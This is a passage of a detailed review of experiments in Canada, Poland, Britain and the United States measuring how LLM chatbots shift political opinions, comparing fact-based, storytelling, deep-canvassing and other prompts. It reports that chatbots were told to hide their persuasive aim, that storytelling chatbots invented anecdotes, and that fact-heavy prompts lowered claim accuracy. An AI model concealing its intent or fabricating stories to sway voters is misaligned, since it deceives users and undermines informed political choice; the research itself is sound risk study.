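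The non-personalized chatbots also had long, restrictive instructions, with prohibitions in capital letters, but they kept most of their persuasive effect. Strict prohibitions alone therefore don't make a chatbot unpersuasive. However, these chatbots could still reason and cite evidence, so comparing them with the no-facts chatbots can't separate the effect of losing facts from the effect of losing reasoned argument.

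In Poland, participants' trust in AI was about 3.4 points lower after no-facts conversations than after ordinary ones (1.2 to 5.7), averaged over the two candidates' chatbots. This fits the idea that people found the no-facts chatbots worse. But trust was also about 2.4 points lower after non-personalized conversations (0.1 to 4.6), which were much more persuasive than the no-facts ones. A slightly worse impression of AI therefore probably doesn't explain most of the drop in persuasion without facts. In Canada, trust was about 1.5 points lower without facts, and the interval included zero.

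Lin and colleagues modelled their ban on an earlier experiment by Costello and colleagues, in which GPT-4 was ineffective at debunking conspiracy theories when it could not use facts and evidence. That result suggests the pattern extends beyond elections, but the objection still applies, because the earlier ban could have damaged the chatbot in a similar way.

A better test would have some chatbots reason and answer objections without citing specific facts, and others cite facts without building arguments on them, since the ban combined these effects. Raters who did not know the instructions could judge whether each chatbot was coherent and responsive. Researchers could also vary the number of facts from none to many while keeping the other instructions the same. If persuasion rose with the number of facts and the quality ratings stayed level, general damage to the chatbot would be a poor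 explanation for the ban's effect. Chen, Kalla and Le compared plain prompts with information prompts, which avoids impairing the chatbot but tests the value of extra facts rather than of having any.

### Why the effects were larger than in the United States

The fairest American comparison is the 3.8-point gap in policy conversations, because the Canadian and Polish chatbots discussed only policy. The gaps of about 10 points were therefore around 2.6 times as large. Besides the greater familiarity of Trump and Harris, Lin and colleagues suggest two possible reasons, but they did not test any of the three:

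- The American election was essentially a contest between two parties, while Canada and Poland have multi-party elections.
- The American chatbots had a mixed message for opponents, since they tried to win them over while also discouraging them from voting. Lin and colleagues dropped the discouragement in the later experiments.

The familiarity explanation has some indirect support. Initial ratings predicted final ones less well in Canada and Poland, where Lin and colleagues' regressions account for 79–80% of the variation, than in the United States, where they account for 94%. This suggests that American opinions of the candidates were more settled, but it doesn't explain why.

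Americans were also much easier to persuade on a less familiar question. Shortly before the 2024 election, Lin and colleagues tested chatbots that argued for or against a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalize psychedelic drugs. Among 193 people without extreme initial views, opinions differed by 22.7 points depending on which chatbot they talked to. The effect may have been larger partly because these people started far from either end of the scale, while many participants in the Harris–Trump experiment did not.

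A change of AI model is a less likely explanation. Lin and colleagues used models from several developers in the later experiments, but the gaps for OpenAI's GPT by itself were 11.0 points in Canada and 7.6 in Poland.

The Canadian chatbots produced a gap of 4.2 points without facts, about the same as the American chatbots produced in policy conversations with facts. Something besides the novelty of the facts may therefore have made Canadians easier to persuade, although both estimates are uncertain. A no-facts condition for the American election would have helped to settle this, but Lin and colleagues did not include one.

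## Eight ways of arguing compared in Britain

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested how facts compare with other methods of persuasion, which banning facts cannot show. Its three experiments in Britain were on a much larger scale, covering about 700 political issues, and randomly gave chatbots one of eight sets of instructions on how to argue. Chatbots with an information prompt moved opinion by 10.60 points on average, compared with 8.34 for chatbots told only to be as persuasive as they could. Later experiments have not always reproduced this advantage.

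The strategies that produced more factual claims also tended to persuade more. This pattern is weaker evidence about the effect of facts than the comparison of strategies is, because the researchers randomly assigned the strategies but not the number of claims.

### How the experiments worked

The experiments ran from December 2024 to May 2025 on Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Hackenburg and colleagues released a preprint in July 2025 and published the work in Science that December. They collected 76,977 responses from 42,357 people. University of Oxford's *Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (2025) reports nearly 77,000 participants, as the preprint does, but that total counts people once for each of the three experiments they joined. This doesn't affect comparisons within an experiment, but it means the three samples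 are not independent of each other. Hause Lin and David Rand worked on both these experiments and the election experiments, so the two research teams overlap.

Each participant received a political proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition in public places, or investing in high-speed rail between distant cities rather than in local transport. They answered three questions about it on a scale from 0 to 100: whether they supported it, whether it was a bad idea, and whether it would have good consequences. They then explained their view in writing, talked with one of 19 AI models for two to ten turns, and answered the same questions again. They could leave after two turns without losing their fee, but the persuasive conversations lasted seven turns and nine minutes on average. The researchers mentioned on the consent form that the study might involve talking to an AI model,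 but told the chatbots not to reveal that they were trying to persuade.

Most people in the control groups chatted with a model about harmless topics such as cats or digital books. The effects therefore compare one persuasive chatbot with a neutral conversation. By that measure, each chatbot in Canada and Poland moved people only about half as far, or about 5 points, because the gaps of about 10 points there combined the effects of two opposing chatbots. Opinions on policy proposals may be easier to shift than opinions of candidates, though the experiments differed in many other ways.

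Hackenburg and colleagues used ten issues for the first set of conversations and 697 others after that. This range is a strength, because the success of an argument type varied a lot between issues in Blumenau and Lauderdale's study. One unusual issue can hardly distort an average over so many, but a campaigner can't tell from the average which strategy suits a particular issue.

### The eight strategies

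Every chatbot had the same basic instruction, which was to win support for the proposal, or to strengthen support that was already there. Its strategy came on top of that:

- Information: lead with evidence the person probably hasn't seen, cite studies and experts, explain complicated facts with analogies, and build a logical case rather than an emotional one.
- Storytelling: open with a short account of someone's experience, invite the person to share their own, and work facts into the stories.
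- Moral reframing: find out which values the person holds, such as fairness or loyalty, and present the proposal as a way of upholding them.
- Deep canvassing: ask open questions, reflect the answers back, and offer evidence or anecdotes only after understanding the person's view. Human canvassers who use this method listen and exchange experiences with voters without judging them.
- Norms: show that other people support the proposal, especially people in the participant's community and respected figures, using local statistics where possible.
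- Debate: pile up arguments like a professional advocate and rebut every objection. The prompt suggests 13 kinds of appeal, including authority, costs and benefits, and comparisons with other countries, for which the researchers drew on Blumenau and Lauderdale.
- Mixed (called "mega" in the paper): choose freely among the other six.
- Plain: "be as persuasive as you can".

So the experiments really compare six strategies, a mixture of them, and a baseline with no advice at all.

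Hackenburg and colleagues checked whether the chatbots had followed their instructions by having GPT-4o rate how strongly each strategy appeared in 1,000 conversations. In every group, the assigned strategy scored highest on average. No human repeated the ratings, and the researchers warn that using one AI to judge another risks circularity. The strategies also overlap by design. A storytelling chatbot may cite facts and an information chatbot may use analogies, so the study compares different emphases rather than pure facts with pure stories.

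### Which strategies persuaded most

The table shows how much further each strategy moved opinion than the plain instruction did, averaged over all the experiments. The last five intervals come from the published standard errors.

| Strategy | Difference from plain instruction, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|
| Information | 2.29 (1.84 to 2.75) |
| Mixed | 1.37 (0.92 to 1.81) |
| Debate | 1.26 (0.81 to 1.71) |
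| Norms | 0.04 (−0.41 to 0.49) |
| Storytelling | −0.02 (−0.47 to 0.43) |
| Moral reframing | −0.78 (−1.23 to −0.33) |
| Deep canvassing | −1.53 (−1.97 to −1.09) |

The information prompt, which required chatbots to concentrate on evidence, increased persuasion by 27% over the plain instruction. It also beat the mixed prompt, which let chatbots pick any strategy, by about 0.9 points. Storytelling made no detectable difference.

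Chatbots using deep canvassing, the least persuasive strategy, still moved people about 7 points further than a neutral conversation did. Campaign advertisements had a smaller effect in Coppock and colleagues' experiments, though views of Clinton and Trump, the subjects of those advertisements, were harder to change.

Information came first in three of the four sets of conversations (the first experiment had two sets). In the other set, which used only ten issues and mostly weaker models, debate beat the plain instruction by 1.97 points and information beat it by 1.41, a difference small enough to be due to chance. Results for deep canvassing varied more. It trailed the plain instruction by 0.7 to 1.5 points in the earlier sets and by 3.5 in the third experiment, which used only the most advanced models of the time.

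The choice of model could affect persuasion more than how the chatbot argued. In the third experiment, a March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion 3.5 points further than the August 2024 version. That difference was larger than the gain from adding the information prompt to the older version. The two versions were probably the same size and differed in how OpenAI had trained them after pretraining.

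### How the researchers counted claims

To find out why some strategies worked better, Hackenburg and colleagues measured claim density. They had GPT-4o list every fact-checkable statement in the chatbots' messages, with enough context to check each one on its own, leaving out obvious statements and common knowledge. In an invented example, the message "Everyone deserves a decent home, and rents in Leeds rose by 8% last year" contains one claim, the one about rents. GPT-4o found 466,769 claims in more than 91,000 conversations.

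Two professional fact-checkers did the same count by hand for 198 messages. Their average counts correlated with GPT-4o's at 0.87, so the automatic method ranks messages much as people would. However, all 198 messages came from the older version of GPT-4o, and the newer models wrote far denser conversations.

The measure is also crude because it counts a decisive statistic the same as a trivial one and a false claim the same as a true one. Ignoring accuracy matters here because the information prompt also lowered the share of accurate claims. The count is per conversation rather than per word, so a chatbot that writes longer messages will tend to score higher. Hackenburg and colleagues' analyses of claim density don't adjust for length, and length predicted persuasiveness in Blumenau and Lauderdale's study.

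In the third experiment, chatbots with the information prompt made about three claims per message, compared with fewer than one for chatbots with the plain instruction. The chatbots with the information prompt also sent slightly fewer messages, so longer conversations are not the explanation.

### Claim density and persuasion

The next table covers the third experiment, where the strategies differed most in the number of claims they produced.

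| Strategy | Claims per conversation | Difference from plain instruction, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Information | 21.8 | 2.8 |
| Debate | 12.8 | 1.2 |
| Mixed | 12.4 | 1.9 |
| Norms | 12.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 6.9 | −0.8 |
| Plain | 4.3 | – |
| Deep canvassing | 2.4 | −3.5 |
| Moral reframing | 2.1 | −1.8 |

Across all the experiments, the correlation between a strategy's claim density and its persuasiveness was 0.77, with an interval from 0.09 to 0.99. The preprint by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) gave 0.76, with an interval from 0.05 to 0.99. The interval is wide because the calculation compares only eight strategies, however many people took part. The data are consistent with anything from a very weak relationship to a nearly perfect one.

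The slope is more precise, with each extra claim associated with 0.30 more points of persuasion (0.23 to 0.38). But this is an average, and later claims may add less than earlier ones. In the second conversations of the first experiment, the information prompt produced 6.4 more claims than the plain instruction and 2.65 more points of persuasion, or about 0.4 points per claim. In the third experiment, it produced 17.5 more claims and 2.8 more points, or less than 0.2 per claim. This drop is consistent with diminishing returns but doesn't prove them, because the two sets of conversations involved different models.

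Hackenburg and colleagues also estimate that claim density explains 44% of the variation in persuasion across all their conditions. A condition here means a particular combination of experiment, model, extra training, strategy and personalization. The estimate took three steps:

1. They trained a machine-learning model to predict the average number of claims in each condition.
2. They measured how much those predictions helped to predict people's final opinions, once they had taken initial opinions and the experiment into account.
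3. They compared that improvement with the improvement from a second machine-learning model, which predicted opinion change directly from the features of the condition.

The second model gives the most that anyone could predict from knowing the condition, and claim density predicted 44% of that. Among AI models that had been through their developers' own training, such as GPT-4.5, the figure was 75%. The calculation covers only differences between conditions and leaves out most differences between individuals, so these percentages do not measure how much of people's change of mind was due to facts.

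### Why the link with claims is weaker evidence

Hackenburg and colleagues assigned the strategies at random, but not the number of claims. The information prompt raised that number, but it also told the chatbot to cite experts, answer misconceptions and build a logical argument. If the logical structure persuaded people and also brought in more claims, claim density would still correlate with persuasion. The 44% figure has the same weakness, since the effects of other differences between conditions, including the model's general ability, are attributed to claims.

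The American correlation between facts and persuasion could arise because persuadable people ask more factual questions. Hackenburg and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing averages across randomly assigned groups, which contain similar proportions of such people.

Some of their own results suggest that the number of claims is not enough by itself. The norms prompt produced almost three times as many claims as the plain instruction in the third experiment. At 0.30 points per claim it should have been about 2.3 points more persuasive, and it was 0.9 points less persuasive. It also did 2.8 points worse than the mixed prompt, with nearly the same number of claims. (In the earlier experiments, norms did slightly better than the plain instruction, which is closer to what the slope predicts.)

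Differences between models show a similar pattern. With the information prompt, Grok-3 made 35 claims per conversation and GPT-4.5 made 22, yet Grok-3 moved opinion by 11.8 points and GPT-4.5 by 15.5. Grok-3's claims were also accurate less often, and the two models surely differ in other ways.

The researchers also tested what they call reward modelling. They trained a separate model to predict which replies would persuade, and at each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies and sent the one with the highest score. Among the open-source models in the second experiment, this raised persuasion by 2.3 points and the number of claims by only 1.15. At the average rate per claim, the extra claims would account for about 0.35 points. Most of the improvement must have come from something else, perhaps better claims or a better way of putting them.

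Hackenburg and colleagues repeated the analysis using participants' ratings of how far they agreed that they had learned a lot, instead of a count of claims. Strategies with higher ratings were also more persuasive, with a correlation of 0.90 (0.55 to 1.00). This makes it unlikely that the link between claims and persuasion comes only from how GPT-4o counted them. But participants gave their ratings after the conversation, and someone who has just changed their mind has a reason to say they learned something.

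It is also unclear how claims would persuade people. Hackenburg and colleagues cite the elaboration likelihood model as one of the theories in which substantive information is especially persuasive, but in that model people can also be persuaded by the number of arguments without weighing their content. The poor result for norms counts a little against the idea that people respond only to quantity, because a dozen claims about public support should then have been as persuasive as a dozen about costs or consequences. To test this, researchers would have to vary the number and relevance of the claims separately while keeping the tone and length of the messages constant.

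### Personalization

Political campaigns have long hoped, and their critics have feared, that messages tailored to each voter would persuade far better than general ones. Hackenburg and colleagues tried three ways of tailoring them. First, they gave the chatbot the participant's initial rating and written reasons. Second, they trained models on conversations that included these details along with age, party and other characteristics. Third, they gave the same information to the model that selected replies.

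Without personalization, the average effect was 8.5 points, and personalization added 0.43 points (0.22 to 0.64). That is less than a fifth of what the information prompt added, and no personalization method in any of the experiments added as much as 1 point. This estimate is far more precise than the Polish one, which could not rule out a large benefit.

The two results measure slightly different things. In Poland, the non-personalized chatbot was instructed not to adapt to what the voter had written. The British chatbots without personal details could still respond to what people typed during the conversation, and most were prompted to do so. The 0.43 points are therefore the gain from having personal details in advance, and the gain from responding to what people write could be larger.

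Hackenburg and colleagues take the small effect as support for theories that different people respond to messages in much the same way, which Coppock and colleagues also concluded from advertisements. That is plausible, and the consistency across three methods supports it. But these models may have had useful information and used it poorly. A model from early 2025 may have been worse than an experienced canvasser at choosing which argument about hospitals to try with a retired nurse.

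### Conversation against a static message

In the first and third experiments, some participants read a single 200-word message instead of having a conversation. GPT-4o's message moved opinion by 6.1 points, and a conversation with GPT-4o moved it by 2.9 points more. GPT-4.5's message moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation moved it by 3.6 points more. With both models, the conversation was about 50% more persuasive than the message.

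The conversations may have been more persuasive because a chatbot can answer objections, or because several minutes of conversation contain far more material than a 200-word text. The experiments don't separate these explanations. Testing a static text as long as a typical conversation, with as many claims, would show how much of the gain comes from the exchange itself.

The gain also seems to have been short-lived. A month later, Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants from the first experiment again. The table shows the results for people who answered both times.

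| GPT-4o, first experiment | Effect immediately, in points | Effect after a month | Share remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| First conversation | 8.8 | 3.2 | 36% |
| Second conversation | 9.0 | 3.8 | 42% |
| Static message | 6.1 | 3.0 | 50% |

The shares of the effect that remained after conversations are similar to those Lin and colleagues found in the United States. The static message lost less of its effect. After a month, it was nearly as effective as the first conversation, which had covered the same ten issues. The estimates are too imprecise to show that conversation had lost all of its advantage, and they are consistent with a remaining difference of a point. But a campaign that cares about opinions on election day has less reason to prefer a chatbot than the immediate results suggest.

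These figures also combine all the strategies, so they can't show whether the information prompt's advantage lasted. A strategy that changes fewer minds at first could still have the larger effect later if its effects fade more slowly.

### Did deep canvassing get a fair test?

That possibility matters most for deep canvassing, because its reputation rests partly on lasting effects. Hackenburg and colleagues trace the method to field experiments by David Broockman and Joshua Kalla, one of which found that doorstep conversations durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. In Britain, chatbots told to use the method were less persuasive than chatbots given no advice. Although this result is solid for those chatbots, it is poor evidence about deep canvassing itself.

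A human canvasser can share a personal experience in return for the voter's, but a chatbot has none to share, and the deep canvassing prompt did not instruct it to invent any. That left open questions and reflective replies, followed by evidence or anecdotes. The storytelling prompt got around the same problem by instructing the chatbot to tell the story of someone it had recently spoken to online, which meant making one up. People who know or suspect that they are talking to a machine may also not feel listened to. Hackenburg and colleagues note that people may see AI as less empathic, and say that their results concern only these strategies as the models carried them out.

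Broockman and Kalla's canvassers also tried to change feelings about a group of people, whereas most of the British proposals were about matters such as tax rates, planning rules or energy prices. Participants may have had no strong feelings or relevant experience to discuss on these subjects. Moral reframing has a similar problem, since it is hard to connect someone's deepest values to the details of council tax.

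Lack of time is a less convincing explanation. Participants could leave after two turns, before a deep canvassing chatbot had argued for anything, but on average they stayed longer with these chatbots than with any others. In the third experiment, deep canvassing chatbots sent nearly eight messages per conversation, about one more than chatbots given the plain instruction. They still made only 2.4 claims, so they either kept asking questions or argued in general terms.

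GPT-4o's ratings show that the chatbots roughly followed the prompt, but not whether they did it well. A skilled canvasser could judge that better by reading the transcripts. Participants also rated how well understood they felt. If the deep canvassing chatbots scored no higher than the others on this, their listening had failed before any persuasion began. A fairer trial would use issues on which the human method has worked, give trained canvassers and chatbots equal time, and measure opinions again months later.

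## When asking for facts does not help

*Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* reused the British information prompt in two American experiments with 19,145 people and seven newer models. On average, chatbots told to argue with facts won over no more people than chatbots simply told to persuade, though they did slightly better on the finer of the study's two measures of opinion. The information prompt made OpenAI's GPT models less persuasive and most of the others somewhat more persuasive.

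### The two experiments

Chen, Kalla and Le ran the first experiment in August 2025 with 12,988 people from Prolific. The chatbots argued either against raising the federal minimum wage from $7.25 to $15 an hour or for making illegal immigrants eligible for in-state tuition, the lower fees that state colleges charge residents. The models were Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-4.1 and Grok 4. Most of the control group watched an unrelated video.

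In November 2025, the researchers recruited 6,157 people for a second experiment on the same issues, using Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3, GPT-5 and Grok 4. This time each chatbot argued against the view its participant had expressed beforehand, so chatbots argued both sides of each policy.

In both experiments, chatbots were randomly assigned either the information prompt or a plain one. The plain prompt contained instructions to persuade the user, stay on topic and be concise, but no advice on how to argue. In the first experiment, the median conversation had seven turns, in which the chatbot wrote 614 words and the participant 68.

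### Counting converts

Participants answered on a five-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree". For their main results, Chen, Kalla and Le coded each answer as 1 if the person agreed at all with the chatbot's side and 0 if they were neutral or opposed it. An effect of 0.20 therefore means the conversation raised the share of people on the chatbot's side by 20 percentage points.

This is easy to understand, but it discards a lot of information. It counts someone who moves from neutrality to mild agreement as fully persuaded, but someone who moves from strong disagreement to neutrality as not persuaded at all. The table shows the effects on both measures, compared with the control group.

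| Experiment and issue | Binary, plain | Binary, information | Five-point, plain | Five-point, information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First, minimum wage | 0.133 | 0.139 | 0.492 | 0.545 |
| First, tuition | 0.210 | 0.196 | 0.556 | 0.581 |
| Second, minimum wage | 0.137 | 0.140 | 0.566 | 0.628 |
| Second, tuition | 0.184 | 0.158 | 0.533 | 0.536 |

On the binary measure, the information prompt did very slightly better on the minimum wage and worse on tuition. Averaged over the four rows, with more weight on the more precise estimates, it did worse by about half a percentage point, which could easily be due to chance.

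On the five-point scale, the information prompt was ahead in every row, by a weighted average of about 0.04 points. A five-point scale has four steps, so this equals about 1 point on a scale of 0 to 100. The margin of error is between 0.7 and 1 point, depending on how much of the uncertainty comes from the control group that both prompts share. These data therefore suggest a small gain from asking for facts, less than half of the 2.29 points in Britain. Chen, Kalla and Le concluded that the information prompt had no overall advantage, which is right for the binary measure they had planned to use before they collected the data, but too strong for the five-point scale.

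The results may differ because facts soften people's opposition without changing which side they take. The five-point result is the fairer comparison with the British experiments, which averaged answers on 0–100 scales, but a campaign that needs a majority would care more about the binary result.

### GPT and the other models

The next table gives the results for each model, averaged over the issues. The last column converts the change on the five-point scale to a 0–100 scale.

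| Model | Binary, plain | Binary, information | Change | Change on a 0–100 scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.185 | 0.192 | +0.007 | +2.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.164 | 0.182 | +0.018 | +2.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.171 | 0.127 | −0.044 | −2.4 |
| Grok 4 (August) | 0.148 | 0.156 | +0.008 | +0.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.174 | 0.203 | +0.029 | +3.6 |
| Gemini 3 | 0.159 | 0.136 | −0.023 | +1.5 |
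| GPT-5 | 0.204 | 0.110 | −0.094 | −5.9 |
| Grok 4 (November) | 0.104 | 0.137 | +0.033 | +4.3 |

The standard errors in the second experiment look large compared with the differences between effects. Claude Sonnet 4.5's effects of 0.203 and 0.174 have standard errors of 0.052 and 0.054, respectively. Taken at face value, these give the difference of 0.029 a margin of error of about 0.15. Even GPT-5's drop of 0.094 would fall just short of significance, with a margin of 0.097.

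But these standard errors are the wrong ones for comparing prompts. Each effect is an average over four combinations of issue and side, and the effects differed greatly between them. Claude Sonnet 4.5 raised agreement with its side by 31 percentage points when it argued for in-state tuition and by only 7 when it argued against. This spread makes each average uncertain. Comparing the prompts within each combination and then averaging the differences removes most of that uncertainty, because both prompts were tested on the same four combinations.

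By this calculation, which uses the published estimates, the information prompt made GPT-5 about 8 percentage points less persuasive, with a margin of error of about 3 points. It made Claude Sonnet 4.5 about 3.5 points more persuasive and Grok 4 about 3 points more, but each gain is barely larger than its margin of error. Gemini 3 became about 1 point less persuasive, which could be chance. These margins are rough. Several published standard errors for a single prompt are no larger than those for both prompts combined, which is odd because a single prompt covers only half as many people.

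The loss for GPT is the most reliable of these results. It appeared in all six combinations of experiment, issue and side, on both measures, and in two models. Claude's gain is less consistent. In the second experiment, the information prompt raised the share of people Claude converted by 6 to 9 points on the minimum wage but did not raise it on tuition.

The prompt also changes which model ranks as most persuasive. Chen, Kalla and Le rank Claude first and Grok last when they average over both prompts. In the second experiment, GPT-5 was the most persuasive model with the plain prompt and the least persuasive with the information prompt. Anyone who tests models with a single prompt could therefore get the ranking badly wrong.

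Without GPT, the results almost match the British ones. The other three developers' models gained an average of about 2 points on the 0–100 scale in the first experiment and 3 in the second, one below the British figure and one above it. But the information prompt can help OpenAI's models too. In the British experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues found that GPT-4.5 and the newer version of GPT-4o benefited more from it than the older GPT-4o did.

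### Ten strategies and what went with them

Chen, Kalla and Le had AI models read the transcripts of the second experiment to find out what the more persuasive chatbots were doing. They wanted to draw their list of strategies from the conversations, whereas earlier researchers had started from lists of known strategies.

The researchers gave GPT-5 mini two sets of ten conversations at a time, such as ten from GPT-5 with the plain prompt and ten from GPT-5 with the information prompt. They included how persuasive each set had been and asked for three likely causes of the difference. They repeated this with several batches, kept the causes that recurred, and merged similar ones, which left ten strategies. GPT-5.2 then rated all 4,790 conversations on each strategy, from 1 (absent) to 5 (central). Because GPT-5 mini had the persuasion results when it proposed causes, the ten strategies are guesses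 about why some sets were more persuasive, and they need testing on new data.

Finally, the researchers checked, one strategy at a time, how each rating related to the change in a person's opinion on the five-point scale. A research assistant also checked the ratings of 100 conversations, and the last column shows how closely the research assistant and GPT-5.2 agreed.

| Strategy | Opinion change per rating point | Correlation with human ratings |
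|---|---|---|
| Calls to action | 0.379 | 0.91 |
| Rapport and affirmation | 0.121 | 0.61 |
| Collaborative framing | 0.113 | 0.29 |
| Questions about the person | 0.085 | 0.46 |
| Tailored replies | 0.082 | 0.64 |
| Appeals to morals and values | 0.043 | 0.56 |
| Concrete alternatives and compromises | 0.026 | 0.74 |
| Explicit sources, evidence and numbers | 0.007 | 0.88 |
| Hedging and tradeoffs | −0.117 | 0.11 |
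| Argumentative framing | −0.334 | 0.51 |

Calls to action, such as urging someone to sign a petition, were associated with much larger changes of opinion. Argumentative framing, in which the chatbot keeps telling the person that they are wrong, was associated with smaller ones. Sources and numbers had almost no relationship with opinion change (the interval was −0.013 to 0.026). The human and AI raters agreed closely about evidence, so poor measurement doesn't explain the lack of a relationship. They hardly agreed at all about hedging, so the hedging result deserves little weight.

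Like Lin and colleagues' ratings of 27 strategies, these numbers are only correlations, because chatbots adapt to the person. In one published conversation, a chatbot argued against in-state tuition and told the person to contact their representatives only after writing "glad we're on the same page". The plain prompt encourages this, because it tells the chatbot to strengthen the views of people who already agree. A call to action may therefore be a sign that the person has already been persuaded. Argumentative framing has the opposite problem, because a chatbot has more to rebut when someone keeps resisting.

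Comparing only conversations that had the same model and prompt gives nearly the same results (0.410 for calls to action and −0.368 for argumentative framing). This rules out the possibility that generally persuasive models just happen to make more calls to action. It doesn't rule out reverse causation, which arises within each conversation.

Chen, Kalla and Le suggest that calls to action may explain why GPT-5 did so well with the plain prompt. GPT-5's average rating for calls to action was 1.81 with the plain prompt and 1.20 with the information prompt. Multiplying that difference by 0.379, the gain in persuasion associated with each rating point, gives a predicted loss of 0.23 on the five-point scale, and the actual loss was 0.24. But a chatbot that persuades more people for any reason will find more of them in agreement, and so have more chances to urge action. The same calculation also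 fails for argumentative framing. GPT-5 was less argumentative with the information prompt (2.61 against 3.13), which should have made it about 0.17 points *more* persuasive.

Average ratings for sources and numbers were about 1.9 with the plain prompt and 4.6 with the information prompt, so most of the variation in evidence came from the prompts. The evidence coefficient of 0.007 therefore largely repeats the finding that the two prompts were about equally persuasive on average, so it can't be used to explain that finding.

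*Artificial Intelligence Can Persuade People to Take Political Actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of calls to action. Chatbots encouraged people in Britain to sign real petitions, using one of eight strategies assigned at random. Some chatbots pushed for concrete plans, and others led people step by step towards a pledge. These approaches raised signing by about 21 percentage points. An information strategy raised it by 16, the least of the eight, but was the most effective at changing opinions of the petition. The effects on signing were concentrated among people who had supported the petition from the start. Calls to action thus seem better at mobilizing people who agree than at changing minds, as one would expect if the 0.379 mostly reflects prior agreement.

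### Why the American and British results differ

Chen, Kalla and Le think the choice of models is one likely reason for the conflict. Their own results show that the model matters, but the newer models' abilities can't be the whole explanation. In the first petition experiment, in September 2025, Hackenburg and colleagues used five models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4. An information prompt raised support for the petition by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.07 for prompts drawn at random from a pool of 200, so the information prompt was still more persuasive with these models. However, a random prompt may be worse than a plain one, and the averages combine the five models, so they could hide a loss for GPT-4.1.

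*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but gave the information prompt to every chatbot that argued about policy. Without a plain prompt for comparison, the experiments can't show whether the information prompt helped.

The information prompt clearly changed the conversations. In the second experiment, the models scored only 1.5 to 2.3 for sources and numbers with the plain prompt, but 4.0 to 4.8 with the information prompt. These ratings are evidence against another possible explanation, that modern chatbots already use so many facts that asking for more is pointless. For GPT-5, a great deal of extra evidence came with much less persuasion, which is hard to reconcile with the view that more facts always persuade more.

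However, those ratings measure how prominent the evidence was, not how many claims there were. A plain chatbot might write, "States with this policy have seen no overcrowding," which is a checkable claim with no number or source. If plain chatbots made many such claims, their claim density could have been fairly high. Using the British method to count claims in the American transcripts would show whether it was.

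The small number of issues probably matters too. Asking for facts made Claude more persuasive on the minimum wage but not on tuition, which suggests that facts may be more useful for some subjects. The average gain in Britain could also have occurred even if many issues showed no gain. But the choice of issues can't explain why GPT and Claude responded differently to the same prompt on the same two policies.

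Unlike the British prompts, the American ones differed in more than strategy. Only the plain prompt included instructions to reply concisely and not use formatting such as bullet points, and only the information prompt included an instruction not to reveal that the chatbot's goal was to persuade. The comparison therefore mixes the effect of facts with those of length, formatting and openness about the chatbot's purpose.

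Length could be especially important for GPT-5. It wrote a median of 1,096 words per conversation in the second experiment across both prompts, while the other models wrote 562 to 769. People wrote only 50 words back to it, compared with 68 to 82 for the others. According to the ratings, the information prompt also made GPT-5 ask far fewer questions about the person, show less rapport and hedge more, which may have made its conversations less engaging. The survey moved people on after 500 seconds, so some may also have run out of time to read everything GPT-5 wrote. Researchers could test these possibilities by giving GPT-5 the information prompt with a strict word limit and the plain prompt without one.

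The best-supported of these explanations is that the effect of asking for facts depends on the model, although the reason is unknown. The Canadian and Polish results don't conflict with this, because they concern removing facts rather than adding them.

### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

The American experiments also compared chatbots with political advertising. In the first, some people watched a 43-second video of a person arguing for in-state tuition. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points, while the chatbots raised it by 20.3, a difference too large to be due to chance. Even Grok 4, the weakest model, raised it by 18.8.

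The comparison is less direct for the minimum wage. Because of a technical fault, people saw a blank page instead of the advertisement, so Chen, Kalla and Le used a result from an earlier experiment, in which an advertisement had moved 9.7% of people to its side. They reweighted the earlier participants to resemble the new ones, which reduced the figure to 5.9%. The chatbots moved 13.6%. Without the reweighting, the chatbots would still have been ahead, but by a smaller and less certain margin.

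The borrowed result came from *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025), whose experiments found chatbots about as persuasive as videos. On three issues, for instance, Claude 3.7 Sonnet matched short campaign advertisements on the binary measure and did slightly worse on the five-point scale.

Chen, Kalla and Le plausibly attribute the chatbots' new lead to progress in AI, but the prompts changed along with the models. In the earlier experiments, Chen and colleagues told the chatbots to listen actively, build rapport and acknowledge emotions, much like the deep canvassing that performed worst in Britain. Those chatbots also wrote less than half as much as the newer ones. Testing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the new prompts would show how much of the improvement came from the model.

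A larger effect in a survey also does not mean that a campaign should replace its advertisements with chatbots. A chatbot conversation takes several minutes and the voter has to take part, while an advertisement can interrupt whatever the voter is doing. Chen and colleagues ran an advertisement on Meta's platforms that offered people $1 to talk with a chatbot. The advertisement was seen by 8,253 people, and 73 wrote at least two messages to the chatbot.

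Chen and colleagues estimated that persuading one voter costs $48 to $74 with a chatbot and $100 with online video advertisements. The comparison depends heavily on how much of the video's effect would remain in a real campaign. Survey participants had to watch the video, so the researchers asked 12 experts to estimate this share. The median answer was 14%, but the researchers used the lowest answer, 1%, while assuming that chatbots would keep their full effect. At 14%, an advertisement would cost only about $7 per persuaded voter. Chatbots would have to be many times more persuasive than advertisements to make up that difference, but in the later experiments they were between one and a half and just over two times as persuasive.

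## Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

Between October 2025 and May 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues ran four experiments, covering 18,978 conversations, in which chatbots and people competed to persuade the same audience. The people included world debating champions and professional fundraisers. The chatbots moved political opinions 4.6 points further than elite debaters did and 5.9 points further than professional canvassers did. But when the researchers made the chatbots write as briefly and slowly as a debater, the chatbots did no better than debaters who had trained against them.

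Every chatbot that argued about policy had the information prompt. These experiments still matter for framing because the researchers counted the claims on both sides, and because slowing and shortening the chatbot's messages removed about two thirds of its claims.

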